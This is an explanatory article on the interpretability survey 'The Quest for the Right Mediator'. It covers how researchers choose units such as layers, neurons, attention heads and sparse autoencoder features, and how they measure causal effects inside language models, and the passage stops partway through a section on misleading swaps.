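# "The Quest for the Right Mediator": choosing the units of a causal interpretability study

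## What the survey argues and the causal terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. A language model uses many layers of arithmetic to turn a text into a probability for each possible next word. Researchers pick out parts of that arithmetic and work out what each contributes, so they have to decide early on what counts as a part. It could be a whole layer, a single number in a layer's output, or an attention head, which moves information from one word position to another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, organizes its survey of the field around that choice.

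Seven of the survey's thirteen authors are affiliated with Northeastern University: David Bau, Millicent Li, Koyena Pal, Nikhil Prakash, Can Rager, Arnab Sen Sharma and Eric Todd. The other six are Aaron Mueller (Boston University), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Jannik Brinkmann (University of Mannheim), Samuel Marks (Anthropic), Aruna Sankaranarayanan (MIT) and Jiuding Sun (Stanford). The group posted a preprint in August 2024 with the subtitle "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability". *Computational Linguistics* published a revised version in March 2026, with a new subtitle that narrows the subject from neural networks in general to language models. Atticus Geiger, whose methods come up often in the survey, is not an author but worked with Mueller on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods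 on shared tasks.

### The complaint and the thesis

Mueller and colleagues begin the survey by arguing that it is hard to tell whether one interpretability technique improves on another, because most researchers make up their own evaluation for each study and share no theoretical foundation. They add that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic units that make them up. They call such a unit a mediator, meaning any part of a network between input and output through which the input affects the output. Their thesis is that the type of mediator a researcher picks limits what the researcher can find.

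"The Quest for the Right Mediator" illustrates why the choice of unit matters with a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something shallower, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on toxicity is much more likely to behave well on untested requests. The two cases look the same from the outside, and researchers can tell them apart from the inside only if they study a unit that captures the difference.

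Earlier surveys sorted the field by method, separating circuit analysis (finding the subset of units and connections that carries out a task) from alignment search (finding where a researcher can swap one hypothesized variable on its own). But different methods may work on the same units, such as attention heads, and then they share the limitations of those units.

The thesis is close to a truism, since someone who looks only at single neurons will not find a pattern spread over fifty of them. It matters because people can easily read "we found no clean representation of X" as a fact about the model, when the result may be due to the unit the researchers chose.

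### A history told in units

Mueller and colleagues tell the history of the field as a series of changes of unit, mostly in response to bigger networks. They start with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which popularized backpropagation, the standard procedure for training a network by working out how each connection weight affects the error. Its networks were small enough to read weight by weight. One learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle, using just two hidden units. Inputs at equal distances from the middle have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical row sum to zero, both hidden units stay off, and the output turns on. The weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives every half-row pattern a different sum, so the two halves of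 an asymmetrical row can't cancel.

Another of Rumelhart and colleagues' networks learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Six hidden units encoded the person, and the researchers could interpret several of them. One mainly separated English from Italian, another tracked the generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. To make the weights easier to interpret, they shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update. The survey calls this paper arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study.

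For the next two decades, researchers automated the reading with programs that converted a trained network into a list of rules or a decision tree, often after pruning the network to a manageable size. Larger networks produced too many rules for anyone to understand, and in the 2000s researchers turned to visualization. From 2012 on, they increasingly studied a few large shared models instead of small ones they had built themselves, and relied on fast correlational tools such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that a prediction is most sensitive to.

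Probes became the standard tool with the large language models of the late 2010s. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, from a model's activations (the values its parts take on a given input). Researchers usually took a whole layer as the unit. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Probing was already prominent when Belinkov (2021) reviewed its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*.

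Around 2018, researchers began to change models' activations. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It often chose the wrong verb form when other nouns stood between the subject and the verb. Their probes suggested that in the failed sentences, the model's information about whether the subject was singular or plural had gone wrong early, around the subject. So they stopped the model just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, nudged the activations in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and let the model read on. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical but meaningless ones.

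This is decent evidence that the later steps of the LSTM use the pattern the probe had found. The model's own grammar did not improve, since the experimenters supplied the right answer each time. The edit also changed whole state vectors at once, so it could not trace the effect to anything smaller. To do that, researchers needed a way to score units one at a time.

### Mediators, interventions and effects

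The scoring method came from causal mediation analysis, a general framework for causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others had developed. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language models and explained it with an example of Pearl's. A drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. A neuron inside a network can also be a mediator.

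A causal graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. A neural network's computation is already a causal graph, since every number in it depends on earlier numbers. That graph is complete but far too big to read, so the researcher wants a smaller one whose nodes are mediators and which still explains how the model does a particular task.

To test whether a candidate belongs in the smaller graph, the researcher makes an intervention, setting the candidate's activation to a value it would not have taken on this input, and observes the effect on the output. The survey's running example is subject–verb agreement. The input is "The key", and the measure is m = p(is) − p(are), the probability that the next word is "is" minus the probability that it is "are". The counterfactual input is "The keys", a minimally different text that flips the right answer.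 The mediator is one neuron, which here means one dimension of the vector that some layer outputs. The values of m below are invented.

| Input | Neuron's value | m |
|---|---|---|
| "The key" | its own | 0.50 |
| "The keys" | its own | −0.50 |
| "The key" | copied from "The keys" | 0.20 |
| "The keys" | copied from "The key" | −0.20 |

The total effect is the effect of changing the input without intervening inside the model. Here m falls from 0.50 to −0.50, a drop of 1.00. The total effect does not show which components caused the drop.

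The indirect effect is what the neuron does while the input stays put. The formula is

IE = m(natural run) − m(run with the mediator reset)

and with the invented numbers IE = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Copying the value over from the counterfactual input, as in the third row, is called activation patching. The positive sign means that the neuron's natural value was favoring "is".

The direct effect is the effect of changing the input through every route except this neuron. To measure it, the researcher feeds in "The keys" but holds the neuron at its "The key" value, and m drops by 0.70. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the numbers were chosen that way, but they may not in a network with nonlinear parts.

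In the journal version, the equation subtracts in the order given above, but the caption of the diagram that illustrates it reverses the order, which would make this indirect effect −0.30. The discrepancy doesn't affect the substance, but it matters when comparing signs between papers.

The replacement value also affects which neurons a study finds. A value from "The keys" changes the grammatical number of the subject and, ideally, nothing else, so it picks out neurons that are sensitive to number. An ablation aims to remove whatever information the neuron holds, for instance by setting it to its average, so it also picks out neurons that affect the output for other reasons. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may well make "is" less likely after "The dog", but this reveals almost nothing about how the model handles agreement in general.

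### The gender bias study

Vig and colleagues applied these terms to stereotypes in five versions of GPT-2. For the neuron experiments, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They measured the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. In their illustration, "he" has a probability of about 0.03 after the nurse prompt and "she" about 0.22, a ratio of roughly 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron at that word position to the value it would have had for "man".

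For attention heads, they needed sentences with two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", replaced "she" with "he", and intervened on each head's attention from the pronoun.

The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all neurons. An untrained copy of the network had a total effect of 0.117 on the profession prompts, against about 112 for the trained one, so the bias comes from training. For the strongest heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised the researchers because these models are so nonlinear.

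The head and neuron experiments place the bias in different parts of the network. The first six heads that the search selected all came from layers 4 and 5, in the middle, while the neuron results point to the word embeddings and the first hidden layer, at the beginning. The two experiments also used different sentences and different swaps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. Still, someone who had run only one of them would have been confident in an incomplete answer, which is roughly what the survey warns about.

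The result also depended on the choice of counterfactual. When the replacement word was "person" and the pronoun was "they", the neuron effects spread across all the layers. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that the plural "they" complicates this condition, that the main setup treats gender as binary, and that they tested only English templates. The concentration result is solid for these prompts, but it doesn't describe everything GPT-2 does with gender.

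### Where indirect effects mislead

Mueller (2024) published *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, a critique of the counterfactual approach, a month before the survey's preprint appeared. Mueller points out that the approach misses causes when more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose two neurons can each produce "is" on their own. Resetting either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

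Causal dependence also does not reliably pass along a chain. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a unit in a network can affect a second unit that affects the output and still show no effect on the output itself.

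Mueller demonstrates the problem in practice on Pythia 70M, a small language model, as it continues a numbered list. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier found a unit in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but found nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran their method and changed only m, from a difference between next words to the activation of that unit. This revealed a chain of detectors that the earlier analysis had missed, first for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. However, tracing every influence soon produces a graph too large to interpret, so the researcher has to decide how much of it the question requires.

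### Three goals, and what counts as success

Mueller and colleagues therefore tie the standard of success to the purpose of the study, and distinguish three purposes. Their examples all concern a model that answers multiple-choice questions. A company that wants to know when the model will fail on future questions needs to explain the model's behavior. Someone who asks whether the model represents truthfulness as a concept in its own right is verifying a hypothesis. An engineer who wants to correct particular wrong answers is localizing and editing.

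The survey applies four criteria throughout: sparsity (using as little of the network as possible), generality (covering as wide a range of data as possible), selectivity (capturing the phenomenon of interest and little else), and faithfulness (matching what the full model does). Treating the entire network as a single mediator could score well on generality, so the survey excludes such trivial answers.

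When the goal is to explain behavior, human understandability is also a criterion, since an explanation that nobody can follow is useless. It matters less for verifying a hypothesis, because the researcher starts with a hypothesis they already understand. The important criterion there is a variant of faithfulness that the survey calls counterfactual faithfulness, which is whether changing one variable of the hypothesized mechanism changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. For example, if a model adds by carrying a digit, removing the carry should change an answer of 21 to 11.

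For localization and editing, performance on the practical task matters most, followed by sparsity and generality, which help prevent side effects. Retraining every parameter, for example, might fix the wrong answers but break much else. Understandability hardly matters. The survey treats faithfulness as trivially satisfied once the edit changes the model's behavior. This is a rather weak sense of the word, because a successful edit shows that the edited part of the model can influence the answer, but the original error may have arisen somewhere else.

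These criteria can be hard to measure. Studies commonly measure faithfulness and increasingly measure sparsity. Measuring generality requires carefully built test data from outside the original distribution, which few studies have. Researchers mostly assume that selectivity follows from faithfulness and sparsity, but according to the survey, this assumption still needs checking. There may be no reliable measure of human understandability.

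The 2024 preprint already had the three goals, but it listed its criteria separately, in a passage on future benchmarks, as five metrics for circuits: faithfulness, generalization, completeness, minimality and interpretability. The journal version moves the criteria to the front, applies them to all types of mediator, and states which ones matter for which goal. It renames minimality to sparsity, generalization to generality, and interpretability to human understandability, and it adds selectivity. Completeness, the requirement that a circuit include every relevant component, has no direct successor, even though a circuit can reproduce a model's behavior quite well while leaving out a redundant route to the same answer.

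## Choosing the unit: layers, neurons, attention heads, directions and subspaces

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer normally adds to this vector twice, through an attention block that brings in information from earlier tokens and an MLP, or feedforward block, that processes each token's vector separately. A researcher can intervene on any of these vectors or on parts of them. Mueller and colleagues cover the options from coarse to fine. Coarse units are few and tend to do well on generality, while fine ones do better on sparsity and selectivity but are harder to search.

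The counts below use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as an example. They follow from the model sizes in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by Li and Subramani (2026).

| Unit | Number in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| Layers | 26 |
| Attention heads | 208 |
| Neurons in the layer outputs | 59,904 |
| Neurons in the MLP activations | 239,616 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (one choice of size) | 425,984 |
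| Directions and subspaces | unlimited |

### Whole layers

There are so few layers that even slow methods can test them all. But a layer's output is a bottleneck, because later layers get all their information from it. In the agreement example, the input is "The key" and the activations are copied from "The keys". If the researcher replaces any one layer's output at every token position, the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have computed for "The keys", and m drops from 0.50 to −0.50. Every layer therefore has an indirect effect equal to the total effect, which the researcher could have measured with less computation by changing the input.

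Replacing the vector at only one position avoids this, as does replacing only what the attention block or the MLP adds. But knowing that a layer holds some information isn't enough to know how the layer encodes it, or how to change it without disturbing everything else in the vector. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend layers mainly for narrowing down a search and for editing, where researchers have used them to update facts stored in a model.

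### Neurons

A neuron is a single entry in one of these vectors. Neurons are easy to go through one by one, and some have recognizable functions. For example, Anthony Bau and colleagues found neurons that handle tense, gender or number in a translation model, and confirmed their roles by intervening on them.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that is sensitive to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Its activation doesn't reveal which of these is present, and changing it could affect all three.

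The usual explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues investigated in 2022. A vector with d entries has only d neurons, but a model can store many more than d concepts in it by giving each one its own direction, as long as only a few are active at a time. Two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

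We can check for A by multiplying the activation by A's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. When only A is active, this gives 1 for A, and the same check gives −0.5 for B and C, so a threshold at zero correctly identifies A. When A and B are both active, each scores 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost. The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so no single label would fit it.

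Grouping neurons helps if a concept is spread over several, but n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, and a group can still mix several concepts. Mueller and colleagues rate single neurons as sparse but neither selective nor easy to understand. They consider neurons more useful for locating a behavior or verifying a hypothesis than for explaining what a model does.

### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads from earlier token positions and writes a vector at the current position, so heads are natural units for questions about context, such as which earlier word a pronoun refers to. There are far fewer heads than neurons, so testing them all takes little compute. But a head's output is a whole vector, and almost every head has several functions.

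Heads also compensate for one another. Suppose one head adds 0.40 to m, and when a researcher removes it, a later head that had been adding nothing starts adding 0.35. Then m falls by only 0.05, and a researcher who ranks heads by indirect effect will probably discard the first head, even though it was adding 0.40. The later head scores zero, since removing it alone changes nothing. Causality researchers call this preemption, and interpretability researchers call it the Hydra effect. Removing heads in combination would reveal it, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of heads. Mueller and colleagues note that the effect isn't limited to heads and call for research on how common it is among other units.

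### Directions and subspaces

If concepts lie along slanted directions, the researcher can use a direction itself as the unit:

d = α·h_i + β·h_j + … + b

Here h_i and h_j are the activations of individual neurons, which change with the input, while the weights α and β and the constant b are fixed. In the three-concept example, weights of −0.5 and 0.87 with b = 0 pick out concept B.

The network contains h_i and h_j, but it doesn't contain α and β as separate quantities. The researcher has to learn them by training an extra component, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of many, each with its own direction. Another training run may produce different weights, and the extra component may capture a pattern that the model doesn't use. Mueller and colleagues therefore expect directions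 to be less faithful than neurons. They still recommend starting with directions, which are sparser, more selective and easier to understand, when the researcher wants to explain a behavior but has no strong hypothesis.

A direction yields one number, which is enough for a concept that varies only in how strongly it is present. Some variables need several numbers, and a subspace spans several directions, so researchers can use it to swap such a variable as a whole. Past work has used subspaces for relationships such as equality or whether one number is greater than another. Finding a subspace usually requires a specific hypothesis and pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. The search also has more freedom than a search for a single direction, so it can in theory learn a concept that was never in the model. Mueller and colleagues recommend subspaces mainly for verifying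 hypotheses.

### Circles and other non-linear representations

Some features do not fit this linear picture. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found features that depend on a vector's length, regardless of its direction, and no fixed weighting of neurons can measure length.

Circles are a milder case. A model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A two-dimensional subspace can contain the circle, but the day depends on the angle, which is not a weighted sum of the two coordinates. Changing only one coordinate can move the activation off the circle, to a point that doesn't represent any day.

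Mueller and colleagues say that non-linear features are understudied and call for more work on them. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues have since found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers in base 10. The same mechanism handles questions about months, weekdays and hours, as Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. The neurons fall into groups that follow repeating patterns of different lengths. Feucht's team found them by first searching for subspaces and then picking the neurons whose output weights lined up with those subspaces. So a cyclic concept can depend on a small number of ordinary neurons, even if finding them takes a search for subspaces.

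### Do SAE features beat neurons?

Mueller and colleagues claim that directions generally give a better trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness than neurons. Their evidence is *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), which shares five of its six authors with the survey. It covers subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M, with four sentence structures that range from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Each input is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

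Marks and colleagues estimated the indirect effect of every unit and kept those above a threshold as the circuit. They then set everything else to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every unit is at its average. A score of 0 means that the circuit adds nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly SAE features, explained the majority of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing just a few of the feature nodes was enough to wipe out performance, against hundreds of neurons. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret.

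Individual circuits vary around these averages. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examine in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Counting nodes also favors features over neurons, because SAEs don't reproduce activations perfectly and the leftover part goes into "error nodes", each of which is a whole vector but counts as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes aren't comparable to neurons. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, although removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

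A bigger problem is that Marks and colleagues did not count MLP activations as neurons. They took their neurons from the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks and from the residual stream. An MLP expands each token's vector (fourfold in Gemma 2 2B), applies a non-linear function to each entry, and then compresses the result to the original size. The MLP activations are the entries of the expanded vector, and the MLP output is the compressed vector.

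In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues ran the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs per task to find circuits and 40 held-out pairs to test them. They found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They hypothesize that a function that acts on one entry at a time encourages concepts to line up with single entries, and that nothing comparable happens in the output.

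SAE features still had a small lead when Arora and colleagues scored units with integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used, which averages the sensitivity of m over several steps between two activations. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which treats the network's non-linear steps as fixed linear ones while it traces influence back from the output. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and SAE features no longer had a lead.

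So the features' lead was due partly to the vector that supplied the neurons and partly to the scoring method. The journal accepted the survey in September 2025, before this result was available, but the survey's general claim now looks too strong. Its definition of a neuron covers both kinds of vector, though it acknowledges in a footnote that neurons in different places often encode different types of features. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had also found no advantage for SAE features over neurons, using a different kind of test.

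Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they found 257 neurons and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups, and scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 questions about state capitals, scaling a single neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

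### Beyond subject–verb agreement

Agreement is a narrow test, and possibly an easy one for neurons. Shilov and colleagues looked for useful groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, recorded which MLP activations seemed to influence each prediction most, and grouped the neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction a lot and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed it little.

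One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four general-purpose neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. The general-purpose neurons rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

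Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. An AI model roughly classified 15.3% of the covered prompts as grammar and only 2.9% as retrieval and computation, so the 200-neuron result for grammar may not carry over to harder tasks. Neurons could still be suitable units for the prompts that weren't covered, since the method examines only the last token position and can miss groups. Shilov and colleagues didn't run the same tests on SAE features.

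They did find that neurons can be redundant, much as heads can. Restoring one neuron from the "an" group, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still removed, recovered most of the effect and cut the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet removing that neuron from the full group made almost no difference. Not every group has this redundancy, as removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

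Li and Subramani asked whether a task's circuit stays the same from one example to the next (consistency) and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks (specificity). They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They selected the top-scoring 10% of units for each example and defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. The figures below use their first scoring method, a version of integrated gradients.

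| Units | Median share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP activations | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits are stable but not very specific to the task, while the fine ones are task-specific but unstable. The circuit found also depends heavily on the scoring method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coarse circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

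SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, did not solve this. They were about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent, with average coverage of 17.3% against 9.4% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits (226 features against 2,242 neurons), and removing them did similar damage. This partly supports the survey's claim, but much of the size difference came from the selection rule. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons, about 24,000 per example, but the top 10% of only those features that differed between the paired inputs, roughly 1,100 to 3,100. The features also came from the residual stream, so the study still doesn't compare two ways to divide the same vector.

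### Roles and fillers

Adding up one vector per concept runs into trouble with word order. If a sentence's representation were the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose that models combine each element, or filler, with a role that marks its position. The combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector to give a grid of numbers. The full representation is

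E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i and r_i are the filler and role vectors, and W and b turn the summed grid into an ordinary activation vector. For a toy example, leave out the verb and let cats and subject both be (1, 0), and dogs and object both be (0, 1). With fillers as rows and roles as columns, "cats chase dogs" gives the grid [1 0; 0 1], and "dogs chase cats" gives [0 1; 1 0]. Adding the two word vectors would give (1, 1) both times.

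McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced the model's representations of the task input, in every layer, with the formula's output. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. They also edited the representations by subtracting one role–filler pair and adding another. After they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model answered as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

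McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model might instead have a separate direction for each pair, such as "cats as subject", which an SAE could find. They left some pairs out when fitting the formula to small letter-sequence networks and to language models' summaries of lists and sentences. The formula usually predicted the missing pairs well above chance, which would be hard to explain if every pair had its own unrelated direction.

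This is good evidence that roles matter on these tasks, but the researchers had to supply the possible roles, and a successful fit doesn't show that the chosen roles are the simplest ones that would work. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products. Each filler-role pair is still an ordinary vector that a researcher can add or subtract, so the proposal mostly extends the linear picture. It does affect where to intervene. When the researchers changed a filler, editing only that token's own representation worked almost as well as editing the later tokens too, but when they changed a role, it worked much less well.

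## Finding the units that matter for a task

After choosing a type of unit, a researcher still has to decide what to replace a unit's value with and how to search all the candidate units in a reasonable time.

### Replacement values

Copying a unit's value from a minimally different input, such as "The keys" for "The key", is the most precise option that Mueller and colleagues compare. But it misses units that the model needs equally for both inputs. For example, a neuron that signals an upcoming verb probably has much the same value for both, so swapping it changes little. Someone also has to write the input pairs, which is easy for a two-way contrast like singular and plural but harder for a variable with many possible values.

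Kevin Meng and colleagues, who studied where models store facts, instead added random noise to a unit's value. The noise had about three times the unit's usual spread. This method needs no second input, and it can reveal any unit that the output depends on. But it doesn't show what the unit contributes, and the results vary from one random draw to the next.

Replacing the value with its mean removes whatever sets this input apart from the others that were averaged, so the result depends on which inputs those are. A mean over agreement sentences keeps what those sentences have in common, while a mean over general text removes some of that too. Setting the value to zero is simpler but harder to justify. If a neuron normally varies between 4 and 6, a 0 gives the later layers a value they have never received, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Copying the value from a randomly chosen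 input avoids this problem.

Minimal pairs miss more of the units that matter than noise and ablation do, but they give fewer false alarms. For someone who studies agreement, the neuron that detects the word "dog" is a false alarm that noise and ablation can produce.

### Testing every unit, or estimating

The most direct method is an exhaustive search, in which the researcher resets each unit in turn, measures its indirect effect, and keeps the units with the largest effects. This requires no hypothesis about how the model works, but it takes one run of the model per unit. Testing every combination of units is infeasible. Researchers can instead build a set greedily, as Vig and colleagues did, or train a mask that selects one, but neither method is guaranteed to find the best set.

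Gradient attribution is much faster. Backpropagation gives the slope of m with respect to every activation at once, meaning how fast m changes as that activation changes. The estimate for each unit is then

IE ≈ slope × (natural value − replacement value)

Suppose a neuron has the value 2 after "The key" and 0 after "The keys", and the slope of m at 2 is 0.05. The estimated effect of the swap is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. But if the slope rises steadily to 0.25 as the neuron's value falls to 0, changing the value from 2 to 0 lowers m by 0.30. The estimate is too small because it assumes the slope stays at 0.05. Averaging the slopes at 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.15, and 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, which is the actual effect. Integrated gradients uses this kind of averaging.

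Mueller and colleagues say that gradient attribution is technically not a causal method, because nobody changes the activation and observes the result. It works well for shortlisting units, which the researcher can then check with interventions.

### Learning directions with probes and sparse autoencoders

To use either method on directions, the researcher first has to learn a finite set of them.

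The weights of a linear probe define a direction. Probes can produce many false positives because the model may not use the information they find. One check is to measure the direction's indirect effect. Another is to erase the concept by repeatedly removing such directions from the activations until no linear classifier can recover it. If its behavior stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that information, at least in linear form.

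Probes also detect only what the researcher thought to label. Kenneth Li and colleagues hypothesized that a model trained on Othello games represents the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that it represents the pieces as "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", labels that swap every turn, rather than as black and white.

An SAE needs no labels. In its basic form, it has an encoder and a decoder:

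f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the model's activation vector, and the SAE learns the matrices W and vectors b. The encoder turns h into a longer list of feature values, f, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value, to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training pushes ĥ toward h while keeping few features active.

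This gives the researcher a finite list of directions to search by indirect effect or by gradient. Until the researcher does that search, the features are only correlational, like a probe's direction. The quality of the list is also hard to judge, because nobody knows the model's true features and ĥ can be close to h even when the features are not the right ones.

### Alignment search: changing 21 to 11

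Alignment search starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. In Mueller and colleagues' example, the hypothesis is that a model might add numbers the way children learn to, with one variable for the ones place, one for the tens place and one for carrying the one.

In 13 + 8 = 21, the ones digits add up to 11, so the model should write 1 and carry 1. In 13 + 5 = 18, there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right, replacing only the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 21 to 11.

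The carry may not have its own neuron, so the researcher trains a rotation, R, that gives the carry a separate coordinate. In this invented example with two neurons, the first coordinate after rotation holds the carry and the second holds everything else.

| Step | 13 + 8 | 13 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (−0.4, 2.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| After rotating with R | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| After copying the carry into 13 + 8 | (0, 2) | |
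| After rotating back | (−1.2, 1.6) | |

The model then continues from (−1.2, 1.6). The researcher changed only one variable, but this changed both neurons. Copying either neuron alone would not have had the same effect.

At first R is arbitrary, so the swap won't produce 11. The researcher compares the model's output with 11, adjusts R to reduce the error, and repeats this over many pairs without changing the model. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out pairs that give the answer the hypothesis predicts. The underlying theory is causal abstraction, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025). Roughly, an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

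A low score doesn't show what is wrong with the hypothesis. The model might add some other way or carry the one in a different layer, or the training data might be too sparse.

### What the searches cost

The example model has 32 layers and 4,096 neurons in each layer's output, and its SAEs have eight features per neuron. The times assume ten runs per second.

| Units | Runs to test each one on a single input pair | Time |
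|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 3 seconds |
| Neurons | 131,072 | 3.6 hours |
| SAE features | 1,048,576 | 29 hours |

These figures are hundreds of times larger in a study with hundreds of pairs. Gradient attribution takes a few passes per pair, however many units there are.

Training takes additional time. The researcher needs one SAE per layer, and Mueller and colleagues say that training an SAE can take more than a day on one high-end graphics processor, even for a model with under a billion parameters. Probes train quickly, and the researcher needs at most 32 of them. A single run of alignment search takes about as long as training a probe, but one common version needs a run for every combination of layer and token position, or 640 runs for a 20-token input.

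### Can a swap work for the wrong reason?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a successful swap doesn't prove that the model uses the learned direction. Their simplest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden neurons whose values are (x, 0, x). The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it always equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

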